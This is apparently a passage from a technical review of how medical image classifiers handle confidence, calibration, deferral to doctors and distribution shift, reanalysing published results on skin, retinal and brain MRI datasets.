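Class weights increase the penalty for errors on rare diagnoses, but the weight is the same whichever wrong diagnosis the network predicts. In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) made the penalty depend on both the true and the predicted diagnosis. During training, their method multiplies the cross-entropy loss on an image by 20 if the network classifies a malignant lesion as benign, and by 5 if it classifies a benign lesion as malignant. The multiplier is 1 if the network is right or confuses two benign or two malignant diagnoses. They call this table of multipliers a severity matrix.

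They tested it on the seven diagnoses of the ISIC 2018 challenge, counting melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis as malignant. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50. The counts are calculated from the published rates, which imply 307 malignant test lesions. Macro F1 is the average F1 score over the seven diagnoses.

| Training loss | Cancers called benign | Miss rate | Macro F1 |
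|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 120 | 39.1% | 0.649 |
| Label smoothing | 118 | 38.4% | 0.669 |
| Focal loss | 121 | 39.4% | 0.692 |
| Class weights | 79 | 25.7% | 0.633 |
| Severity matrix, multipliers 10 and 10 | 100 | 32.6% | 0.650 |
| Severity matrix, multipliers 5 and 20 | 56 | 18.2% | 0.595 |
| Severity matrix, multipliers 1 and 20 | 11 | 3.6% | 0.455 |

Label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, tend to lower confidence, but neither changed the number of missed cancers by more than two. The severity matrix with multipliers of 5 and 20 cut missed cancers by more than half, but its effect on confidence is unknown. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates present their method as a remedy for high-confidence mistakes, but they set no confidence threshold and count every prediction in the wrong group, whatever its confidence.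 Their result therefore shows only that the confident miss rate cannot exceed 18.2%.

In principle the multipliers should lower confidence as well. Suppose a two-class classifier sees lesions of a certain appearance that are malignant 3% of the time. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives them a malignancy score of 0.03, which is a benign call with 0.97 confidence. If each missed cancer counts 20 times, the best malignancy score becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.97) = 0.38, and confidence in the benign call drops to 0.62. But this works only if the network sees enough such lesions to learn how often they are malignant. A network that memorizes a small training set soon classifies every training image correctly. All the multipliers are then 1, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the logits grow.

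The gain in sensitivity also came with a larger rise in false alarms than the published counts suggest. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that false positives rose from 176 with focal loss to 252, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 76.1%. On the standard ISIC 2018 test set of 1,512 images, those accuracies mean 289 and 361 errors. Subtracting the 113 and 109 errors they report within the same group leaves exactly 176 and 252, so these figures almost certainly include missed cancers as well as false alarms. Without the missed cancers, false alarms rose from 55 to 196.

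The network thus found 65 more cancers and raised 141 more false alarms, or about two for each extra cancer. But a fifth of the test lesions were malignant, and if only 2% were, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would mean about 27 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Lowering the ordinary network's decision threshold would also reduce missed cancers and raise more false alarms, but the experiment did not include this comparison. A Vision Transformer showed the same pattern as the ResNet-50. Its miss rate fell from 43.3% to 24.1%, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.0%.

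### Penalizing confidence directly

The loss function of Xu and colleagues treats each training image according to whether the prediction is right and whether its confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.9. For a wrong prediction above 0.9, which they call "inaccurate-certain", the penalty grows with the excess over the threshold. It equals −ln(1 − δ), where δ is the excess scaled to between 0 and 1. If the scaling divides by the largest possible excess, 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 for a wrong prediction at 0.95 and 2.3 for one at 0.99.

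The other three states have penalties too. The loss pulls correct but hesitant predictions up towards 0.9. For the remaining two it uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

$$U = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and 1.61 when five classes share it equally. The loss pushes entropy down for correct predictions above 0.9 and up for wrong predictions below 0.9.

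Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, only the penalties on correct predictions still apply, and these push it towards greater certainty. The results on the APTOS eye photographs fit this. The researchers trained a Bayesian network, which averages many slightly different versions of itself, on all the training images, on half, on a quarter, and on a set balanced by adding altered copies of images from the rare grades. Each cell of the table gives the result without and then with the new loss. AvU is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

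| Training images | Accuracy | AvU | Average entropy when wrong | Entropy when wrong minus entropy when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 70%, 76% | 0.68, 0.76 | 1.20, 0.82 | 0.64, 0.56 |
| Half | 74%, 79% | 0.70, 0.73 | 1.14, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.55 |
| All | 80%, 81% | 0.68, 0.76 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.46 |
| Balanced | 82%, 82% | 0.61, 0.79 | 1.01, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.40 |

On the eye photographs, the network was more certain of its wrong predictions with the new loss than without it in every row of the results table. The gap in certainty between right and wrong predictions, which Xu and colleagues used to measure success on chest X-rays, also shrank in every row. They did not rely on that measure for the eye photographs, arguing that it is unreliable when data are scarce.

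AvU improved in every row, but most predictions are correct, so it can rise simply because the network becomes more certain of everything. A program that marked every prediction as certain would have an AvU equal to its accuracy. With the new loss, AvU is never higher than accuracy on either the eye photographs or HAM10000, where accuracy rose from 81% to 85% and AvU from 0.79 to 0.84. On HAM10000, 16% of test predictions are either wrong and certain or right and uncertain. The figures don't separate the two, so the number of confident errors could have gone up or down.

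This experiment also partly provides the missing test of training-set size, because the smaller sets kept the same mix of grades. Without the new loss, the network's average entropy when wrong rose from 0.85 when trained on all the images to 1.20 when trained on a quarter of them. Contrary to the usual worry, training on fewer images made this network less certain of its errors. Bayesian networks are designed to behave this way, so the result may not hold for the ordinary networks that most developers use. The average could also hide a few very confident errors.

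After training, Xu and colleagues applied two temperatures instead of one. One is meant to sharpen predictions that are already confident and the other to soften the rest. On HAM10000, this cut the ECE from 9.25% to 7.54%. But the method cannot distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, so it would also sharpen a prediction that mislabels a melanoma as a mole with 0.95 confidence.

### A second classifier that overrules the first

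Another approach leaves the network unchanged and trains a small program to detect its mistakes. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, trained two of these programs on the probabilities a ResNet-50 produced for its own training images. The first predicts whether the network's diagnosis is wrong. If it flags an error, the second predicts whether the network confused benign with malignant. If so, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis in the other group.

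On 1,512 ISIC 2018 test images, the system cut confusions between benign and malignant lesions by 34%, from 220 to 145, and raised accuracy from 79.2% to 83.5%. The drop in confusions came entirely from false alarms, which fell from 153 to 75, while cancers classified as benign rose from 67 to 70. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe the result as a gain in safety, but the system was no safer for patients with cancer. On prostate tissue, the same method did reduce missed cancers, from 136 to 115 image patches.

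Both programs receive only the network's probabilities. If the network gives a melanoma a probability of 0.97 for "mole", its probabilities resemble those of thousands of correctly classified moles, so the programs are unlikely to flag it. The published precision and F1 score imply that the error detector found about 39% of the errors by flagging 12% of the images. The researchers also tried a simple rule that flagged every prediction with below-average confidence. It found about 72% of the errors but flagged a third of the images. That is too many for automatic correction, which can make correct predictions wrong, but the rule might suit a clinic where a doctor checks the flagged cases.

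The ResNet-50 in this experiment missed 67 cancers after ordinary cross-entropy training. In another experiment by the same researchers, a ResNet-50 trained with the same loss but a different training recipe missed about 120, on what seems to be a test set of the same size. That difference of about 53 is nearly as large as the reduction of 64 missed cancers from the severity matrix.

### Prediction sets and their blind spots

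Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses. The developer sets aside images with known labels and scores each one as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true diagnosis. For a 95% guarantee, the developer chooses a cutoff that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. The set for a new image contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new patients resemble those in the set-aside images, the set contains the true diagnosis for at least 95% of them on average.

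That average covers all patients, so it gives patients with rare diseases little protection. If 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, a system that leaves melanoma out of all 50 sets and is right about every other lesion meets the 95% guarantee. A separate cut-off for each diagnosis solves this, but it needs at least nine set-aside images of each diagnosis for a 90% guarantee and at least 19 for a 95% guarantee. The validation set that Xu and colleagues drew from HAM10000 has seven dermatofibromas, so the only way to guarantee 90% for dermatofibroma is to include it in every set.

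The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with only one diagnosis, which are the answers a clinic would act on. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis and the other 600 get longer sets that always contain the right one. All 50 permitted errors could then be among the 400, making 12.5% of the single diagnoses wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction sets to decide which predictions to distrust. It tests the method only on everyday photographs from the CIFAR datasets. For each new image, the method finds the 20 set-aside images with the most similar features and builds a prediction set from them. If the set contains only the class the network predicted, the method calibrates the prediction normally with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. Otherwise,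 it pulls the probabilities towards an equal share for each class. With 20 classes and the paper's setting of 0.9, the target for a probability of 0.95 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

A prediction counted as certain if its entropy was below a fixed fraction of the maximum. The table shows the results for 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes.

| Method | Entropy limit | Certain predictions | Certain and wrong, of all images | Error rate among certain predictions |
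|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.4 | 58.6% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.4 | 69.7% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Their method | 0.4 | 52.9% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3 | 55.5% | 3.2% | 5.8% |

At the same entropy limit, the method cut wrong predictions classed as certain from 6.7% of images to 2.4%, mostly by classing fewer predictions as certain. Isotonic regression with a stricter limit of 0.3 leaves nearly as few certain predictions and brings the figure to 3.2%. At equal coverage, the method itself lowers it by only about half a percentage point. The method also raised the ECE to 6.5%, compared with 2.0% for isotonic regression. Gharoun and colleagues accept the higher ECE in exchange for making doubtful predictions look doubtful.

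"Certain" is also a weaker standard here than a confidence of 0.9. With 20 classes, an image that gets 51% for one class and 49% for another has only 0.23 of the maximum entropy, so it counts as certain at either limit. The method also needs two extra sets of labelled images, each with 15% of the data, which would leave about 340 of the 614 melanomas in the de-duplicated HAM10000 for training.

### Handing doubtful cases to a doctor

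Deferral depends on how well a confidence score ranks wrong predictions below right ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets, including the EyePACS retinal photographs. The scores included plain softmax confidence, averages over several networks, approximate Bayesian methods, the distance from an image to the training images of each class, and the output of a second network trained to predict the probability of the true class. No alternative consistently beat softmax. Averaging several networks improved the diagnoses but did not consistently improve error detection.

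A simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues shows why better calibration does not necessarily help. Two models make the same 10,000 predictions, half of them right. One model is calibrated, and the other compresses the same confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their expected calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both rank errors equally well because the compression preserves the order of the confidences. A clinic that defers the least confident fifth of cases would therefore defer the same patients under either model. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, however, about 50 of the calibrated model's 5,000 errors (1%) lie above the threshold, compared with all 5,000 of the other model's errors.

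The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues from the same year also ranked softmax first overall. The newer comparisons concern vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words and can state a confidence from 0 to 100. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues of nine ways to estimate confidence in five such models. The methods differed most among the high-confidence answers that a clinic would act on. Scores computed from a model's internal values often supported safer automation than the confidence it stated, although the result depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

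In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) measured how deferral affects missed eye disease. RETFound is a large network pretrained on retinal images. Mardhani kept it fixed, used it to turn each photograph into 1,024 features, and trained only small final layers to separate referable from non-referable retinopathy. The best result on APTOS came from a layer designed to give less certain predictions for images whose features are far from those in the training data.

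Of the 366 APTOS eyes, 154 had referable disease. An ordinary softmax layer missed 17 of these, and the best layer missed three. When the best layer deferred its 73 least certain cases, about 20%, it missed no disease among the cases it still decided. Chance could account for this drop from three misses to none, because the 95% interval for a rate of 0 in 154 reaches 2.4%.

Lowering the decision threshold also removed the three misses. The next table compares the two remedies for the same layer. Its last column counts the eyes a person has to check, which are those called referable plus those deferred.

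| APTOS, 366 eyes | Missed disease | False alarms | Eyes a person has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold, no deferral | 3 | 30 | 181 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.20 | 0 | 67 | 221 |
| Default threshold, 73 eyes deferred | 0 | 14 | 216 |

The two remedies create almost the same workload. Deferral may still take less time, because a grader can recheck a photograph faster than an ophthalmologist can examine a patient. Mardhani points out that a lower threshold can reduce misses by the same amount, so fewer misses do not prove that the uncertainty estimates are better.

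Results were less reassuring on DDR, a larger collection of 12,522 graded eye photographs. A Bayesian final layer trained on DDR missed 129 of 844 referable eyes. Deferring the least certain 20% of cases cut this to 72, so 8.5% of the referable eyes would still have been wrongly cleared without review. The layer was wrong on about 45% of the deferred cases, compared with 18% of the cases it kept. But more than half of the missed eyes were not deferred. Setting the decision threshold low enough to catch every referable eye would have produced 979 false alarms among 1,034 healthy eyes.

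Confidence again did at least as well as the more elaborate measures. Ranking the DDR cases by entropy gave the same result as ranking them by confidence, because with two classes entropy depends only on confidence. Ranking by two Bayesian measures of disagreement left 75 and 83 misses, compared with 72 for confidence.

The counts in these DDR results add up to 1,878 eyes, the size of the validation set, whereas the test set has 1,879. Mardhani chose these versions of the model for their sensitivity. If that choice used the same validation images, as is normal, the results are somewhat inflated. They also come from models trained and tested on the same collection. When Mardhani applied the APTOS-trained layer to DDR, deferral left 519 of its 616 misses in place, more than random deferral would have.

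### When a threshold selects a diagnosis

Deferral can also fail when the confidence score depends on which answer the model gives and hardly on whether that answer is right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on detecting tumours in brain MRI slices, using 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. They found this pattern in all four models for which they had separate average confidences for right and wrong answers. The confidence scores were part of the models' text output, but softmax scores can have the same problem.

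For the glioma patients, no confidence threshold reduced the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less for any of the eight models, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% error limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers for 24.4% of the slices, and the other models could keep theirs for at most 2.5%. Gemma's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. Its average confidence in "no tumour" answers was 0.905, whether they were right or wrong. Based on these averages, a threshold of 0.95 would mostly accept the "tumour" answers and defer the "no tumour" answers.

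The researchers separated the two effects with an exact formula. Let $c$ be the confidence, $z$ equal 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ be the share of "tumour" answers. Then

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV}) + W$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average confidences of "tumour" and "no tumour" answers, and PPV and NPV are the respective shares of those answers that are right. The term $W$ measures how well confidence separates right from wrong among identical answers, so it is the part that reflects knowledge of individual errors. For Gemma on the glioma patients, about 83% of "tumour" answers and 44% of "no tumour" answers were right. Gemma was also more confident when it answered "tumour", so confidence correlated positively with correctness. Among healthy volunteers every "tumour" answer is wrong, so Gemma's higher confidence in those answers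 made the correlation negative, at −0.82.

Confidence was a poor guide even where it seemed to work. With an allowed error rate of 20%, the best confidence threshold let Gemma keep 48.3% of the glioma slices, while accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence kept 51.9%. But if only 10% of slices showed a tumour, 81% of Gemma's "tumour" answers would be wrong, compared with 17% in the study. The labels come from outlines of the tumour and of treatment effects, drawn on several types of scan, so some apparent errors may be reasonable readings of a single slice. However, restricting the test to large lesions and clearly separate negative slices did not change the result at an allowed error rate of 5% for the four models checked.

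Skin classifiers usually favour "benign". When cancer is rare, a benign prediction reaches 0.9 confidence on much weaker evidence, so a single threshold accepts mostly benign predictions. The earlier example, with 900 benign and 100 malignant lesions, shows how this affects the error rates. Balanced error is the average of the error rates on benign and malignant lesions.

| Error rate | All 1,000 lesions | The 600 accepted at 0.9 or more |
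|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 12% | 5% |
| Benign lesions | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Malignant lesions | 40% | 40% |
| Balanced error | 24.4% | 20.9% |

Deferral cuts the ordinary error rate by more than half, but the classifier still misclassifies 40% of the cancers it does not defer. The balanced error barely improves, which makes it a much better warning of these missed cancers. A report also needs to give the share of each class that the classifier defers, because a system could lower its balanced error by deferring almost every cancer and classifying only the obvious ones. In the example, the classifier defers 50 of the 100 cancers and 350 of the 900 benign lesions.

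A clinic can also set a stricter confidence threshold for benign calls alone, since a wrong benign call can send a patient with cancer home. Choosing that threshold well requires a validation set with many cancers. In the HAM10000 split of Xu and colleagues, the validation set has 61 melanomas, so a threshold that lets through at most 5% of them as confident benign calls would depend on the scores of about three lesions.

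## Tests on images unlike the training data

A clinic usually gets its confidence threshold from developers who chose it on held-out images from the hospital that supplied the training set. The threshold is safe at the clinic only if the error rate above it stays the same there. Suppose a network gives a melanoma a malignancy score of 0.2. It calls the lesion benign with a confidence of 0.8, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.9 sends the case to a doctor. At a second clinic, the camera takes brighter pictures, which lowers the melanoma logit by 1 relative to the benign one. The same melanoma now scores 0.08, the network calls it benign with a confidence of 0.92, and no doctor sees it. The second clinic would need a threshold of 0.96 to keep sending such lesions to a doctor, and it could find that value only from its own labelled images.

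A change in prevalence also changes the probability of disease at a given score, as Bayes' rule shows, and some patients will have conditions that the training set lacked. A test set from the same source as the training set lacks these differences, so researchers measure the effect of distribution shift by testing on images from other sources.

### Stress tests of melanoma classifiers

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained networks to tell melanomas from moles and tested them on seven datasets, five from settings unlike the training data. The networks ranked lesions at least as well as dermatologists, but their confidence was less dependable. On one set of 100 dermoscopic images, a representative network's eighth most confident prediction was wrong.

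The team had recalibrated the networks on validation images and, based on those images, expected the representative network to be right 90.7% of the time. It was right 77.2% of the time on a Veterans Affairs teledermatology service's images, which had not been filtered for quality, so its error rate was about two and a half times the expected rate. Recalibration helped, but the network remained overconfident on every test set.

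Young and colleagues tested this network on two conditions absent from its training data: actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The network was less confident about them than about moles, but its confidence did not differ significantly from its confidence on melanomas (P = 0.754 and P = 0.480). A threshold strict enough to send most keratoses to a doctor would therefore send most melanomas too. A threshold loose enough to let the network classify melanomas would also let it classify keratoses, for which it has no correct answer. The P values do not prove that the two groups are identical, and the team did not count how many keratoses exceeded a threshold.

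Training the network to abstain worked about as well for deferral as standard training. The team used the gambler's loss, which adds "abstain" to the possible answers and penalizes abstaining less than a wrong diagnosis. The resulting networks rejected keratoses no more often than melanomas. A likely reason is that a network can learn when to abstain only from the difficult images in its training set, which contained no keratoses.

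Rotating or flipping an image, or adjusting its brightness or contrast, led to inconsistent diagnoses for 16 of 101 lesions in the teledermatology set. Across the test sets, such changes caused errors on 6.5% to 22% of lesions. The median change in melanoma probability was only 0.014, so most of the lesions whose diagnosis switched were probably already close to the decision threshold. That threshold was 0.209 for the teledermatology set, so a melanoma scored just below it is classified as benign with a confidence of about 0.79. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would still send that case to a doctor. These results are therefore stronger evidence of unstable diagnoses than of high-confidence errors.

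Diagnoses were less consistent across real repeat photographs. Of the 79 teledermatology lesions that had several pictures, 24 (30%) received inconsistent diagnoses. To match dermatologists' sensitivity, the same network needed a decision threshold of 0.209 on the teledermatology pictures and 0.310 on the curated dermoscopic ones. Some of that difference may come from the dermatologists, because their sensitivity set a separate target for each collection.

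### Silent failures across four kinds of image

A silent failure is a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, so nothing prompts a doctor to check it. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared how often these failures occur under different kinds of shift from the training data. They averaged the error rate among predictions above the confidence threshold over all possible thresholds, a measure that Traub and colleagues later criticized for giving too much weight to the most confident errors.

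For skin lesions, they pooled HAM10000 with three other dermoscopic collections and labeled every lesion benign or malignant. To imitate a new site, they trained without the images from one hospital, in either New York or Barcelona, and tested on those images. To imitate unfamiliar disease, they left benign keratoses and actinic keratoses out of training. They also blurred, brightened and distorted the test images and added noise to them. The table gives the averaged error rate, in percent, with plain softmax confidence.

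| Images | Same source | Altered images | New site or batch | Unseen variants of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopy | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | not tested | 12.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |

For skin lesions, unseen variants of disease raised the averaged error rate by far the most, about ninetyfold, to 49.3%. At that rate, the network and its confidence together did no better than random guessing, and may have done worse than always giving the same answer. In HAM10000, benign keratoses outnumber actinic keratoses by 1,099 to 327, so if the test set had a similar mix, a program that called every lesion benign would have been wrong only 23% of the time. The low figures in the same row can also mislead, because most lesions in the pooled collections are benign, and an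 averaged error rate below 1% can hide many missed melanomas.

Bungert and colleagues also tried eight other confidence scores, including approximate Bayesian methods and a second network trained to predict failure. None reliably beat softmax, and the best of them lowered the figure only to 45.5% on the unseen skin lesions. One score performed best when the New York hospital was the new site but poorly when Barcelona was. A developer who picks a confidence score by testing it at one outside hospital therefore cannot assume it will work at the next.

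To find the causes, the team built a tool that plots images by the network's internal features, with similar images close together. Users can click a point to see its image, or list the wrong predictions in order of confidence. In the New York images, some malignant lesions lay deep inside the benign cluster. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the cancers in the training set, and some were silent failures. The benign keratoses had the opposite problem, because their rough, irregular surfaces resembled the training cancers. Brightening a picture could make a malignant lesion look benign, much as in the camera example above.

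Most silent failures lay near the border between the clusters, where a reliable confidence score would have been low. One of the worst lay deep in the benign cluster and involved no shift from the training data. Bungert and colleagues could not tell whether the image showed a rare type of lesion or was mislabeled. The plots suggest explanations, but the team did not test them, for example by retraining the network with more small, round cancers.

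### Unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class

Leaving out the keratoses changed both the proportions and the appearance of benign and malignant lesions. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, separated the two effects by testing on equal numbers of images from every class. They used photographs of animals, plants and objects rather than medical images. Each network learned broad classes such as "dog" from some subtypes, then classified subtypes that were not in its training data. The correct answer was still one of the classes it had learned, as when a classifier is given an unusual form of melanoma.

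A ResNet-50 trained on 25 broad categories correctly classified 91.0% of new images of familiar subtypes, with an average confidence of 93.4%. On unfamiliar subtypes, its accuracy fell to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only to 82.3%. The same pattern appeared with all five network designs and all the image collections, although the drop was smaller on a collection of species photographs with thousands of training subtypes.

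Su and colleagues then damaged pictures of familiar subtypes with blur, noise and similar effects until accuracy had dropped as much as it had on the unfamiliar subtypes. Averaged over four collections, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the damaged pictures and by 9.9 on the unfamiliar subtypes. A network's confidence may therefore fall much less for a sharp photograph of an unusual lesion than for a poor photograph of a familiar one. Tests that only blur or rotate images would underestimate this problem.

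The usual remedies had limited effect. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar subtypes, cut the ResNet-50's ECE on unfamiliar ones from 21.7% to 17.8%. The team also flagged low-confidence images as unfamiliar. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, this method caught only 12% to 16% of the unfamiliar ones in three of the collections and 6% in the species photographs. A measure of distance from the training images did slightly worse than chance. Training on broad labels alone does not push a network to separate the subtypes, so it groups new subtypes with familiar ones.

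Drawing the same number of training images per class from four subtypes instead of one shrank the gap in ECE between unfamiliar and familiar subtypes from 31 to 23 percentage points. This suggests that a hospital assembling a small collection would benefit more from 200 melanomas of several kinds than from 200 similar ones, though nobody has repeated the experiment with lesions. Pretraining also reduced the ResNet-50's gap, from 19.2 to 12.8 points, and made the distance measure useful. Medical classifiers usually start from pretrained networks, so they may be less affected than the main results imply.

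### Eye photographs from another country

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested deferral on images unlike the training data most directly, in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks to detect moderate or worse retinopathy on 35,126 American photographs from EyePACS, then tested the networks on 42,670 other EyePACS photographs and 2,929 Indian photographs from APTOS. The APTOS photographs were taken with different cameras and had more blur and poor lighting.

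In a second experiment, they trained only on eyes with no, mild or moderate disease and tested on 3,524 eyes with severe or proliferative disease. All of the test eyes were diseased, so every error was a missed case.

The table shows how the error rate changed as the networks deferred their least certain cases. Dropout averaging runs each image several times with random parts of the network switched off. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

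| Network and test images | No deferral | Half deferred | 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, American | 11.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary, Indian | 13.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Dropout averaging, American | 9.1% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Dropout averaging, Indian | 13.2% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Variational inference, American | 14.3% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Variational inference, Indian | 15.9% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
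| Ordinary, unseen severity | 25.6% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Dropout averaging, unseen severity | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Variational inference, unseen severity | 28.5% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Deferral cut the ordinary network's error rate by almost two thirds on the American photographs but barely at all on the Indian ones. The more confident half of its predictions contained 18% of its errors on the American photographs and 45% on the Indian ones. On the Indian photographs, the most confident 30% of predictions contained 32% of the errors, about what random selection would give. Mardhani's classifier had the same problem when it was applied to the DDR collection instead of Indian photographs.

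The ordinary network's overall AUC was higher on the Indian photographs (92.2%) than on the American ones (87.4%), and almost every method exceeded the British screening standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian photographs. But among the 30% of Indian cases that the ordinary network was most certain about, its AUC was only 55.4%. Its accuracy on those cases was still 85.4%, so it must have given most of them the same diagnosis. Band and colleagues do not report how many cases received each diagnosis. If the network called most of them healthy, the group would contain about 128 diseased eyes that it missed, or roughly one in nine of the diseased eyes in the test.

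The network tended to be more certain about the Indian images than about the American ones. The chance that it was less certain about a random Indian photograph than about a random American one was 37.6%, where 50% would mean no difference. A threshold set on American images would therefore tend to defer a smaller share of patients in India, where the network's confidence was least informative.

Deferral worked much better for severe disease, perhaps because severe retinopathy mostly looks like a stronger version of moderate retinopathy. Deferring the less certain half of these eyes reduced the ordinary network's misses from about 900 to 120. A clinic would probably see less benefit because it applies one threshold to all its patients. Both the ordinary network and the one with dropout averaging tended to make more certain predictions for severe cases than for milder ones, so a threshold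 that deferred half of all patients would defer fewer than half of the severe cases.

The models also confidently classified some eyes with severe disease as healthy. Band and colleagues plotted the uncertainty of wrong predictions and found that many had values near zero, both for the ordinary network and for variational inference. Variational inference was thus among the best methods when the country changed but among the worst when disease severity changed, so good performance under one shift doesn't show that a method is reliable under another.

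The team used 733 Indian photographs, along with American ones, to choose training settings, without training on them. Both accuracy and deferral improved clearly on the remaining Indian photographs. This is easier than collecting a new training set, but a clinic still needs diagnoses for some local images before it switches the system on.

### Darker skin and phone photographs

Dermatologists describe skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). HAM10000 consists mostly of types 1 and 2, which *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) cites as a reason for caution in interpreting any comparison between skin tones. Several studies have measured accuracy on darker skin, with uneven results. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022), a network trained on the lightest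 skin recognised neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, in 24.3% of cases on the darkest skin and 31.1% on intermediate skin. It recognised psoriasis in 75.3% of cases on the darkest skin and 49.5% on intermediate skin.

Few studies also examine confidence. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained a network to separate benign from malignant lesions in PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs. They found that the network's ability to rank lesions did not differ significantly between light and dark skin, but several calibration measures, including ECE, looked worse for dark skin. The calibration difference disappeared when they reduced the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

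The cause is a bias in ECE itself. ECE adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences in either direction count as error. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions at a confidence of 0.9, the share it gets right will differ from 90% by seven percentage points on average. With 200 predictions, the average difference is 1.7 points. PAD-UFES-20 has about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one, so the smaller group would look several times worse even if the network were equally well calibrated for both. Ricci Lara and colleagues confirmed the bias with artificial data in which they knew the true probabilities.

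Their result removes one apparent piece of evidence for overconfidence on darker skin, but it does not show that confidence is equally reliable across skin types. Only 1,494 of the photographs have a recorded skin type, and only about 70 of those show dark skin, split across training, validation and testing. A large difference in the confident miss rate could easily go unnoticed in so few cases.

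*Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025), a study of software that outlines psoriasis, notes that networks often give lower scores to diseased areas on the darkest skin, so a single cut-off misses more of them. If a cancer classifier's malignancy scores were also lower on the darkest skin, it would confidently label more cancers there as benign. None of these studies has measured whether this happens.

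Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tried to examine calibration by skin type in the three best entries from the 2020 ISIC challenge. They tested the models, without retraining them, on PROVE-AI, a set of 603 images from a New York cancer centre that includes 95 melanomas. The set had too few patients with skin types 4 to 6, so they analysed only types 1 and 2. The models were miscalibrated on new data and often overestimated risk. Unlike the error in the camera example, overestimated risk produces false alarms more than confident misses.

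A change of camera can also harm the reliability of a model's confidence more than its ability to rank cases. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, developed a four-class model on HAM10000 and another dermoscopic collection, then tested it on the smartphone pictures of PAD-UFES-20. Macro F1 fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. Calibration worsened and the model could decide fewer cases itself, but the AUC was comparatively stable, as it had been in the retinal benchmark.

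General-purpose models that accept images are no safer for photographs taken by patients. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three such models reported an average confidence of 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 in their first diagnosis across 318 cases. Their confidence was nearly the same for cases dermatologists had found easy and cases they had found hard, so a confidence threshold could hardly separate the two.

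### What public collections cannot represent

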